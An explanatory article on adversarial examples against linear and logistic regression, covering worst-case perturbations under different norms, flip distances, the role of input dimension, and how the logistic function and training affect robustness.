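# Adversarial Examples Against Linear and Logistic Regression

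## What are linear and logistic regression, and what would it mean to attack them?

Linear regression and logistic regression are two of the simplest ways to turn a list of measurements into a prediction. Linear regression predicts a number, such as how far a patient's diabetes will progress over a year, and logistic regression predicts which of two classes an input belongs to, such as spam or legitimate mail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), a paper mainly about deep neural networks, which stack many layers of computation between input and output. Partly for that reason, many people assume that a model without these layers is too simple to have adversarial examples.

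Linear models and logistic regression are simple, but Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, count both among the methods open to attack. The models' simplicity does make exact analysis possible. A short formula gives the most damaging change against a linear model, whereas an attacker usually has to search for a damaging change against a deep network, without proof that it is the worst. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, give this as the reason to study linear models, since the mathematics is tractable and adversarial examples still occur.

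### From inputs to a score

An input x is a list of numbers, for instance pixel brightnesses, word counts or blood measurements. A linear model holds a weight vector w, with one weight for each input, and a constant b. It multiplies every input by its weight, sums the results and adds the constant:

z = w·x + b

The result z is the score. For example, a model with weights w = (2, −3) and b = 1 gives the input (1, 0.9) a score of 2 − 2.7 + 1 = 0.3.

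In linear regression the score is the output, so this model predicts 0.3. (Regression papers, including the one by Ribeiro and colleagues, often write β where this account has w.)

Logistic regression passes the score through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the model's probability p for one of the two classes, called the "positive" class. A score of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.57, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Inverting the function shows that the score equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so statisticians call it the log-odds or logit.

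The model usually predicts one class when the probability is above 0.5 and the other when it is below. Since σ(z) is above 0.5 exactly when z is above zero, the predicted class depends only on the sign of the score. The inputs whose score is exactly zero form the decision boundary, which in the example is the straight line 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 = 0. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The boundary is flat even though the probability is a curved function of the score. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US standards institute NIST, accordingly defines logistic regression as a type of linear classifier.

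Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. Each class k has its own weight vector and constant, which determine its score z_k. The model's probability for class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two classes, the formula reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the scores. The boundary between any two classes is still flat. Much of the early evidence on linear models comes from softmax regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Such a model has ten weight vectors of 784 numbers each, and the literature calls it "shallow" because it has no hidden layer.

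Training sets the weights to make a loss small. For linear regression, the loss is typically the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For logistic regression, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to make the same loss large.

### How big is a change?

The symbol δ denotes the change, or perturbation, so the model receives x + δ instead of x. The budget ε is the largest size δ may have. Size has three common definitions, shown here for the two-number change δ = (0.3, −0.4).

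| Norm | How to compute it | Size of (0.3, −0.4) | Permitted changes, with two inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | largest entry, ignoring signs | 0.4 | a square |
| ℓ2 | ordinary (Euclidean) length | 0.5 | a disc |
| ℓ1 | sum of the entries, ignoring signs | 0.7 | a diamond |

The choice of norm hardly matters with two inputs, but it becomes very important as the number of inputs grows. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only when the norm is stated. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on an MNIST image lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.25 each. That same change has an ℓ2 size of 7 and an ℓ1 size of 196. An ℓ1 budget of 0.25 would only let the attacker change a single pixel by 0.25, or spread that amount over several.

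Each norm suits a different kind of change. The ℓ∞ norm suits small changes spread over a whole image. The ℓ1 norm suits text, at least when each input is 1 if a word occurs and 0 if it doesn't, because the ℓ1 size of a change is then the number of words the attacker added or removed.

### When does a changed input count as adversarial?

In the earlier model with weights (2, −3), changing the input from (1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.0) lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.2 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.45, which flips the predicted class. The ℓ∞ size of the change is only 0.1.

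Whether this is an adversarial example depends on what the numbers stand for. The change must be small, and it must leave the correct answer unchanged. If the second input measures a tumour that has grown from 0.9 to 1.0 centimetres, the correct diagnosis may have changed too, in which case the model was right to switch.

Nobody can check the second condition by formula, since a formula for the correct answer would make the model unnecessary. In practice, researchers use the budget ε instead and have to argue that it is small enough to leave the correct answer unchanged. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes two such arguments. The first is hard to dispute. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. If every entry of δ is smaller than that, no sensible classifier should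 respond to it, at least where the classes are well separated. The second argument defends an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 for MNIST, about sixty times larger, on the grounds that each pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. That seems fair for MNIST, but other datasets would need their own justification.

A small norm is a convenient sufficient test for "looks the same", but images can also look the same when the norm of their difference is large. For example, sliding a digit one pixel to the left leaves it the same digit but can be a large change in all three norms.

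An attack on linear regression is measured by how much damage it does, because the model predicts a number and there is no boundary to cross. Ribeiro and colleagues let the adversary choose the permitted change that makes the squared error as large as possible.

A linear model can withstand random noise and still fail when a smaller change is made in a direction chosen on purpose. One of the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked was a softmax regression on MNIST. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images, the model misclassified 5.0% of them, no more than its usual error rate. When they used changes computed for that model, with a root-mean-square size of 0.062 per pixel, it misclassified every image.

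Researchers define the attacker's task in two ways. In the version Li and colleagues present first, the attacker has a fixed budget ε and looks for the δ within it that raises the loss most. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the model output a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first version measures how often the model fails at a given ε, and the second measures how far a given input is from failure. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that their search method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the global one. The loss is convex in the input for softmax regression but generally not for deep networks, where the method only approximates the minimum.

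### Attacks on a finished model

In these attacks, w and b are fixed after training, and the attacker controls only the input. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, uses the established name for this, evasion, and distinguishes it from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns bad weights.

Poisoning also works against linear regression, and Vassilev and colleagues list such attacks on models for health and business data. Poisoning concerns how far a few corrupt training rows can move w, whereas evasion concerns how far a small δ can move the output while w stays fixed. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial example" for evasion, and their glossary defines it as a modified testing sample that makes a model misbehave at deployment time.

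The standard starting assumption, called the white-box setting, is that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Few real attackers know this much. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the assumption is very strong, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

### How the effect became a deep-learning story

The earliest adversarial examples targeted linear models. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Biggio and Roli recount this history with some impatience, because many papers were by then dating the field's start to 2014. Biggio had a stake in the matter, having led one of the pre-2014 attacks, but Vassilev and colleagues also trace adversarial examples for linear spam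 filters to 2004.

Adversarial examples gained wider attention in December 2013 through a paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They changed photographs in ways people could hardly see, and a leading image-recognition network then labelled the pictures "ostrich". They mentioned only deep networks in their abstract, but three of the six models in their main MNIST comparison were softmax regressions, which differed only in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. For each model, they measured the average change needed to reduce its accuracy on the training images to zero. This was 0.062 for the softmax regression with the lightest penalty, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. By this measure, the linear model was about as easy to fool as the networks, although it made far more mistakes on clean test images (7.4%, against roughly 1.6%). The two softmax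 regressions with heavier penalties took larger changes to fool, 0.1 and 0.14, and were even less accurate.

These linear results got little notice at first, and early explanations of adversarial examples were about deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the input space. Ordinary test data almost never lands in a pocket, but the pockets are so densely scattered that there is one near almost every image. They said they did not understand how often such pockets occur. Others guessed that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial examples, perhaps together with too little regularisation.

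This explanation is hard to apply to softmax regression. Its boundaries are flat and the inputs it assigns to a class form one unbroken region, so there are no isolated pockets where adversarial examples could lie. In an influential reply, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough when there are many inputs, because many changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. They also objected that people had read the results as showing a flaw particular to deep networks, when linear classifiers share it. The misreading persisted, and in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for a general data-science audience, Goodfellow listed the idea that deep learning is more vulnerable as a common misconception.

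Their 2014 paper makes two separate claims. The first is that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples in a linear model with enough inputs, which follows from arithmetic. The second is that linearity is also the main reason deep networks have them. This is a claim about what those networks learn, and researchers still dispute it.

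## How far can a small change to the input move a linear score?

When an attacker replaces x with x + δ, the score becomes w·(x + δ) + b. Multiplying out gives w·x + w·δ + b, and subtracting the old score leaves one term:

change in score = w·δ

The change in the score does not depend on x or b, so the same δ moves the score by the same amount at every input, however far that input is from the decision boundary. This amount is the change in the log-odds in logistic regression and the change in the prediction in linear regression.

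### The worst change within a budget

To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker chooses the δ that maximizes w·δ without exceeding the budget ε. To lower the score, the attacker reverses the sign of every entry in δ. The best δ depends on which norm defines the budget.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can change each input independently by up to ε. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, a sum with one term per input, and the term for input i can't exceed ε|w_i|. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign brings every term to its limit, so the largest possible increase in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

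The dot product w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest when δ points the same way as w, so under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best change is w scaled to length ε. It moves the score by ε times the length of w.

Under an ℓ1 constraint, the absolute changes to the inputs can add up to at most ε. Changing input i by one unit changes the score by |w_i|, so the attacker can move the score furthest by changing only the input with the largest |w_i|.

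In all these cases ε multiplies some norm of the weights, but ℓ2 is the only case where the same norm also measures δ. The norm of the weights is called the dual norm, written ‖w‖* below. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it in general as the largest value of |w·δ| when δ has size at most 1. The table applies it to the two-input model from earlier, with weights (2, −3), at an input whose score is 0.3.

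| Budget on δ | Best δ | Dual norm of w | Largest score change at ε = 0.1 | Smallest ε that reaches the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | ε in the direction of each weight's sign | sum of absolute weights: 5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| ℓ2 | w, scaled to length ε | length of w: 3.61 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| ℓ1 | all of ε on the largest weight | largest absolute weight: 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The earlier change from (1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.0) lowered the score from 0.3 to −0.2, the largest drop that any change of the same ℓ∞ size could cause.

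### When the label flips

The last column of the table comes from a division. An attacker can move the score by at most ε‖w‖*, and has to move it by |z| to reach the boundary, so the smallest budget that gets there is

|z| / ‖w‖*

and anything larger crosses over. For the ℓ2 norm this is the ordinary geometric distance from the input to the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves it unchanged, because the score and the dual norm both grow tenfold. Large weights alone therefore don't make a label easy to flip. What counts is the size of the score relative to the size of the weights.

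An attacker can move the score by ε‖w‖* using the δ given in the table, and no permitted change can move it further. If an input's score is further from zero than ε‖w‖*, no attack within the budget can change its label. This makes robust accuracy, the share of examples still classified correctly after the worst permitted change, easy to compute for a linear model. One counts the test examples whose score is on the correct side of zero by more than ε‖w‖*, without running an attack.

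Guarantees for other models are much looser. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved one for any classifier whose scores vary smoothly with the input. Their proof adds up the slope of the score along the path from x to x + δ and limits each step's contribution with Hölder's inequality, the general rule behind the dual norm. Because the slope of a curved model varies, the bound uses the steepest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood, and the certified radius may fall well short of the true one. They derived the bound for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and warned that the computation grows quickly with further layers. In a linear model the slope is w everywhere, so the bound is exact.

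When a flat boundary can separate the data without errors, the linear classifier that is hardest to fool is the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. *Bridging the Gap* states this result and credits it to earlier work by Ben-Tal and colleagues. Finding this classifier means finding the weights with the smallest dual norm that still give every training example a sufficiently large score on the correct side. The largest-margin classifier depends on the norm used to measure distance, so the one most robust to ℓ∞ changes generally differs from the one most robust to ℓ2 changes.

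The formula assumes that inputs can move freely in both directions. But a black pixel can't get darker, and a spammer can't remove a word that the email doesn't contain. These limits only reduce the attacker's options, so the guarantee still holds, but the smallest change that flips the prediction may be larger than |z|/‖w‖*, and the best change depends on the input. Hein and Andriushchenko treat pixels confined to the range from 0 to 1 separately, with a procedure that takes little more time than sorting the pixels.

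### More than two classes

In softmax regression, the label changes when some other class's score overtakes that of the current one. The lead of class c over class j is z_c − z_j. This difference is itself a linear score, with weight vector w_c − w_j, so everything above applies to it. The smallest change that lets class j draw level has size

(z_c − z_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖*

and the smallest change that flips the label is the minimum of this over all the other classes, as Hein and Andriushchenko show.

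A class with a lower score can be easier to reach than the runner-up. Suppose three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the dual norm of the weight difference is 4 between the first and second classes but 10 between the first and third. Making the first and second classes tie takes a budget of 1/4 = 0.25, while making the first and third tie takes only 2/10 = 0.2.

Using differences between weight vectors also avoids mistaking large weights for vulnerability. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the scores for an input by the same amount, so no prediction changes. The individual weight vectors may become enormous, but the model is exactly as hard to fool as before. Goodfellow and colleagues make a related point about penalties on the size of the weights, which treat each class as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for it. A single δ usually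 can't line up with all the weight vectors at once, so such a penalty overstates the danger.

Ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of classes, so an attacker needs at most 90 directions if we ignore the limits on pixel values. With two classes, the attacker needs only two directions, w and its reverse.

### An example with ten inputs

Andrej Karpathy, in his blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (March 2015), gave an example small enough to check by hand. It is a logistic regression with ten inputs and no constant, and every weight is 1 or −1:

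x = (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1)

w = (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1)

The positive products of input and weight add up to 10 and the negative ones to −13, so the score is −3. Karpathy then moves every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each of the ten moves adds 0.5 to the score, so the score rises from −3 to 2 and the probability of the positive class rises from about 5% to 88%.

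This is more than the attack needed, because the absolute weights sum to 10 and changing each input by 3/10 = 0.3 is enough to reach the boundary. That is the smallest sufficient change in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm, the length of w is √10, or about 3.16, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is 3/√10, or about 0.95. In the ℓ1 norm it is 3, and the attacker could apply all of it to one input, for instance by lowering the 5 to a 2.

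Now suppose someone moves every input by 0.5 but picks each direction by coin toss. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns, all the same size in all three norms. The label flips only if at least nine of the ten moves go the right way, which happens in 11 patterns, or about 1%. In another 45 patterns, eight moves go the right way and the score lands exactly on zero.

The example shows how the attack works, but the change is too large to go unnoticed. The ten inputs have an average absolute value of 2.3, so a change of 0.5 is more than a fifth of the average, and it alters three of the inputs by half their value. Karpathy points out that an image may have tens of thousands of inputs instead of ten, so an attacker can succeed with a far smaller change to each.

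### Why random noise does so little

Suppose a model has n weights, each with absolute value m, and every input moves up or down by ε. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every move pushes the score the same way, the score changes by εmn. If the directions are random and independent, the average change is zero and, because the variances of independent terms add, the standard deviation is εm√n. The worst-case change is therefore √n times the typical random change.

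With ten inputs this factor is about 3.2. Karpathy also trained a linear classifier on 64 by 64 pixel colour photographs, which have 12,288 inputs at three colour values per pixel. With that many equal-sized weights the factor is about 111. If each weight is 0.01 and each input moves by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changes with random signs typically shift the score by 0.004, and changes with the worst signs shift it by 0.48.

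Real weights differ in size, which narrows the gap under an ℓ∞ budget. The factor is then the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. It equals √n when all the weights have the same absolute value, and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates, because the attacker then needs to match only that weight's sign.

For changes of a fixed ℓ2 length, the factor is about √n whatever the weights are, because a random direction in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given w. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved this for two-class linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended it to several classes. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) covers other norms, but only for a randomly chosen weight vector, which excludes the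 case where one weight dominates.

*Robustness of classifiers* also considers an attacker who can optimise δ only within a randomly chosen subspace of k dimensions. The change then has to be about √(n/k) times as large as the worst-case change. With 12,288 inputs and a subspace of 123 dimensions (1% of the total), it has to be only ten times as large, whereas random noise would have to be 111 times as large.

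For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the factor is 28. This is consistent with the results for the softmax regression that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, which was robust to random noise but not to smaller computed changes. Passing a test with random noise is therefore almost no evidence of how a linear model will perform against an attacker.

### Does a model with more inputs break more easily?

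Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the formula εmn for the shift in the score, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change to the input stays at ε. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear model responds only to the part of an input that lies along w, so a faint pattern in that direction can outweigh everything a person would see in the image.

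Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this argument unconvincing because the score w·x is also a sum over n inputs. If weights and pixels keep the same typical values as the image grows, the score grows in proportion to n, as the shift does, and the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same.

They tested this on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. Their model was a linear support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for a large margin and that they regard as largely equivalent to logistic regression for this purpose. They trained one on the original images of 28 by 28 pixels and another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation, with a little random noise added to both sets. Each made errors on 2.7% of the digits. They then looked for the ℓ2 size of change that would make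 each model misclassify 99% of the test digits:

| Image size | Number of inputs | ℓ2 change that fools 99% | Root-mean-square change per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 31 | 0.16 |

The number of inputs rose by a factor of 51, and the change per pixel stayed about the same. The changes to the digits were equally visible at both image sizes.

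Karpathy's example behaves the same way if we list every input twice. With twenty inputs, the score is −6 and the absolute weights sum to 20, so the smallest change that flips the classification is still 6/20 = 0.3 per input. Duplication doubles both the score the attacker must overcome and the amount by which a given change per input can move it. The ℓ2 size of the smallest change grows by a factor of √2, from 0.95 to 1.34, only because it has more entries.

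A linear classifier with many inputs can have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 by 100 pixels in which the left half was random noise and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. Their linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Reaching its boundary takes a change of 0.5 in each of the 5,000 pixels on the right, which turns that half grey, so a person could no longer tell the class either. The formula εmn gives a large shift for these 10,000 inputs too, but small changes to the pixels still don't reach the boundary.

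#### What the extra inputs contain

So the number of inputs alone doesn't determine how small a change can flip the prediction. If the weights are equal in size and b = 0, the smallest change per input that flips it, as a fraction of the average absolute input, is the size of the net score divided by the sum of the absolute contributions. In Karpathy's example that is 3/23, or 13%. The model is fragile because contributions of 10 and −13 nearly cancel, leaving a score that is small relative to the combined size of the weights. Extra inputs lower the fraction only if they add more to the sum of absolute contributions than to the size of the net score.

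Goodfellow and colleagues are right about inputs that are individually weak and independent of one another. When a model adds up n such inputs, the signal grows in proportion to n while the random variation grows only as √n, so the model can reach high accuracy even though each input carries little evidence. An attacker only has to cancel that small amount in each input. With 10,000 inputs instead of 100, each can be ten times weaker for the same accuracy, and the change per input needed to flip the classification is then also about ten times smaller.

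Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this with square images that each contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount *a* in the vertical class and darker by *a* in the horizontal class. A person would tell the classes apart by the line's direction, but no linear classifier can do that for these images. A linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly by adding up all the pixels, for any *a* above zero, but an attacker can defeat it by changing every pixel by *a*. Fawzi and colleagues proved that no other error-free linear classifier for these images is more robust in the ℓ2 norm. In their example, *a* is 0.1 divided by the width of the image in pixels, so the change needed per pixel shrinks as the images get larger.

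The extra pixels in the enlarged digits differ from those in this case because interpolation produces pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours. Anyone with a good classifier for the small images could apply it to the enlarged ones by averaging the copies, so enlarging the images can't reduce the achievable robustness per pixel.

#### Copied pixels can still do harm

Training doesn't always achieve the robustness that is possible, though. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) includes an experiment that seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin. It also enlarges MNIST images, to widths of 56, 84 and 112 pixels, by copying pixels, and trains a model with a single linear layer at each size. On the original images, the model classified 92.4% of clean digits correctly, and 53.9% after the worst change with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Accuracy after the worst change fell to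 about 18% at a width of 56 pixels and about 5% at 84, while accuracy on clean digits barely changed.

Weight decay removed the effect. With a penalty that increased with the image size, the model kept between 96% and 100% of its original accuracy under attack at all three sizes, and lost at most about 1% of its clean accuracy. The paper concludes that there is "no inherent relationship" between the number of inputs and vulnerability. It argues that the penalty works because it keeps larger inputs from distorting the scale of the loss.

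A simple calculation suggests a further reason. Suppose a pixel has one exact copy. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) give identical scores on every clean image, because only their sum matters when the two pixels are equal. But an attacker who can change each pixel separately by up to ε can raise the score by ε with the first pair of weights and by 9ε with the second, by moving the pixels in opposite directions in the second case. Gradient training without a penalty doesn't correct this, because it adjusts both weights by the same amount at each step and so preserves the difference between their random starting values. Weight decay shrinks the difference, and the support vector machine used by Tanay and Griffin has such a penalty built in, which would explain why they saw no added fragility.

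Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) quantified this effect in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They pointed out that Goodfellow and colleagues had treated m as fixed, whereas training normally starts with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, so that the scores don't grow with the number of inputs. The worst-case shift is then proportional to ε × n × 1/√n, or ε√n. This grows more slowly than the original formula implies but still faster than the score, because random weights don't line up with the image and their contributions largely cancel. The single-layer model on enlarged MNIST roughly followed this prediction when it had no weight decay. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues themselves found the same growth in deep networks trained on enlarged photographs, and it weakened and finally disappeared as they regularised more strongly.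 They thought it odd to blame the images, because a higher resolution ought to make classification easier.

Tanay and Griffin describe the same danger geometrically. If the data hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt a long way towards that direction while barely changing how the model classifies real examples, and it ends up very close to all of them. In one of their calculations, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the classifications. The differences between neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image are directions with this kind of low variance.

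Real photographs fall between copied pixels and independent ones, since a higher resolution adds some new detail and much repetition. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large images to widths between 64 and 400 pixels rather than enlarging small ones. They trained 192 deep networks, each at a single resolution, and consistently found that higher resolutions made the networks easier to fool. For one network that classified photographs of vegetable seeds and compressed each image first, the root-mean-square change that fooled 90% of the images fell from about 0.0054 to 0.0026. Because these are deep networks, the question remains unsettled for linear models, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the images or the networks are responsible for the effect.

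## Does the logistic function amplify an attack or dampen it?

A perturbation within the budget can move the score by at most ε‖w‖*. The logistic function dampens the effect of this change on the output, because even at the decision boundary, where its S-shaped curve is steepest, the curve is flatter than the straight line it replaces. People often assume that the steepness near the boundary amplifies small changes and makes the attack worse than it would be with a linear output.

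### How steep the curve is

Differentiating σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) gives e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))², which factors into

slope = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

The slope of the logistic function at probability p is p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/4, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. So the probability never changes by more than a quarter of the change in the score.

The exact limit is a little lower, because the slope falls off on both sides of zero. A score change of Δ has the most effect when it runs from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, and the probability then moves by

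σ(Δ/2) − σ(−Δ/2) = tanh(Δ/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. This is close to Δ/4 when Δ is small and levels off at 1 when Δ is large. Since the score can move by at most ε‖w‖*, the probability can move by at most tanh(ε‖w‖*/4).

In the two-input model with weights (2, −3), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a score change of up to 0.5, so the probability can move by at most 12.4 percentage points. The earlier change from (1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.0) moved the probability by almost exactly that much because the score went from 0.3 to −0.2, a range nearly centred on zero.

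The bound of a quarter compares numbers in different units, so it doesn't mean that attacks on logistic regression do a quarter of the damage of attacks on linear regression. A probability can only range from 0 to 1, so a change of 25 percentage points is large. In linear regression, a change of 1 in the output could be trivial or disastrous, depending on what the model predicts. The bound does show that the logistic curve doesn't itself amplify an attack.

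### Percentage points, ratios and odds

The logistic function amplifies an attack only in the sense that a given score change moves the probability more when the score is near the boundary than when it is in the flat tails. The table shows the effect of raising the score by 1 from different starting points.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Probability grows by a factor of | Odds grow by a factor of |
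| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.72 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 | 2.3 | 2.72 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.5 | 2.72 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 | 1.07 | 2.72 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 1.01 | 2.72 |

An attack's effect on the predicted probability is greatest in the middle of the curve when measured in percentage points, but greatest at the low end when measured as a ratio. If a lender sets aside money in proportion to each borrower's probability of default, a rise from 1% to 2.7% nearly triples the sum, even though the curve is almost flat there.

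The odds grow by the same factor in every row. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding Δ to the score multiplies the odds by e^Δ, whatever the starting score. Logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so on that scale the logistic function neither amplifies nor dampens an attack.

In the ten-input example from *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, the attack raises the score by 5 and the probability from 5% to 88%. This gain of 83 percentage points is close to the maximum for a score change of that size, which is tanh(5/4), or 85 points. Each of the ten moves adds 0.5 to the score and so multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, but the gain in probability varies. The first move adds about 3 points, and the sixth, which brings the score to zero, adds 12. Over all ten moves, the odds of the positive class rise from about 1:20 to about 7:1, a factor of e^5, or about 148.

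### Why the curve can't flip a label

The predicted class depends only on the sign of the score z, which the logistic function σ can't change. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary, |z|/‖w‖*, therefore doesn't depend on σ.

A different threshold doesn't change this. Suppose a mail provider blocks only messages with a spam probability above 99%. That means a score above ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, so the spammer has to cross a boundary parallel to the original one. Probit regression replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve. Swapping the curves in a trained model would change every probability except 50%, but it wouldn't change any labels at the usual 50% threshold. The curve does matter during training, because it affects the loss, which determines w.

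Inputs near the boundary are easy to flip because their scores are close to zero. The same is true of a linear support vector machine, which has no logistic function.

#### Confidence and robustness are different things

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no flipping distance, but it does change every probability except 50%. Here is the two-input model again, with its weights and constant rescaled:

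| w and b multiplied by | Probability at (1, 0.9) | Probability at (0.9, 1.0) | Smallest ℓ∞ change from (1, 0.9) to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 57.4% | 45.0% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 95.3% | 11.9% | 0.06 |
| 100 | above 99.9999% | below 0.0001% | 0.06 |

All four models give the same label to any given input and are equally easy to fool. Someone who saw only the probabilities might think the first model's predictions were uncertain and the last model was very secure.

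Within a single two-class model, inputs classified with more confidence are farther from the decision boundary, as long as the inputs can move freely. The distance is the absolute log-odds divided by ‖w‖*, and ‖w‖* is the same for every input. It can differ between models, so using confidence to compare distances across models also requires knowing their weights.

A classifier can be inaccurate and still assign high confidence to its predictions. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Karpathy trained linear classifiers on 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories. One classifier with very little regularisation got only 2.8% of images right, yet small perturbations made it assign 100% confidence to wrong classes.

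### Why training makes the weights grow

Ordinary training produces the same effect as this rescaling when the data are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can classify every training example correctly. Doubling any weights that separate the data moves every score further to the correct side, so the loss falls. Doubling them again reduces it further. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of weights minimizes it.

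Logistic regression can reduce its training loss without moving its decision boundary. This happens in a model with one input, weight w, no constant and two training examples, a positive one at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1. The loss on each example is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.31 for w = 1, 0.0067 for w = 5 and 0.000045 for w = 10. The boundary stays at x = 0, so flipping either example's classification always takes a change of 1 in x.

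Once w is fairly large, each step of gradient descent adds an amount proportional to e^(−w), so the weight grows slowly, like the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching w = 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching w = 10.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the same thing happens on every linearly separable dataset, for logistic regression without a constant or a penalty on the weights. The length of w grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction converges to the one that gives the largest ℓ2 margin.

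The weights can therefore grow without bound while the model approaches the best achievable ℓ2 robustness on its training data. This happens very slowly. After t steps, the training loss shrinks like 1/t, but the gap between the model's margin and the largest possible one shrinks only like 1/log t. The result also depends on the training method. When Soudry and colleagues used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the model separated the data but did not converge to the largest-margin boundary. Even the boundary with the largest ℓ2 margin may be easier to fool with ℓ∞ changes than another boundary would be.

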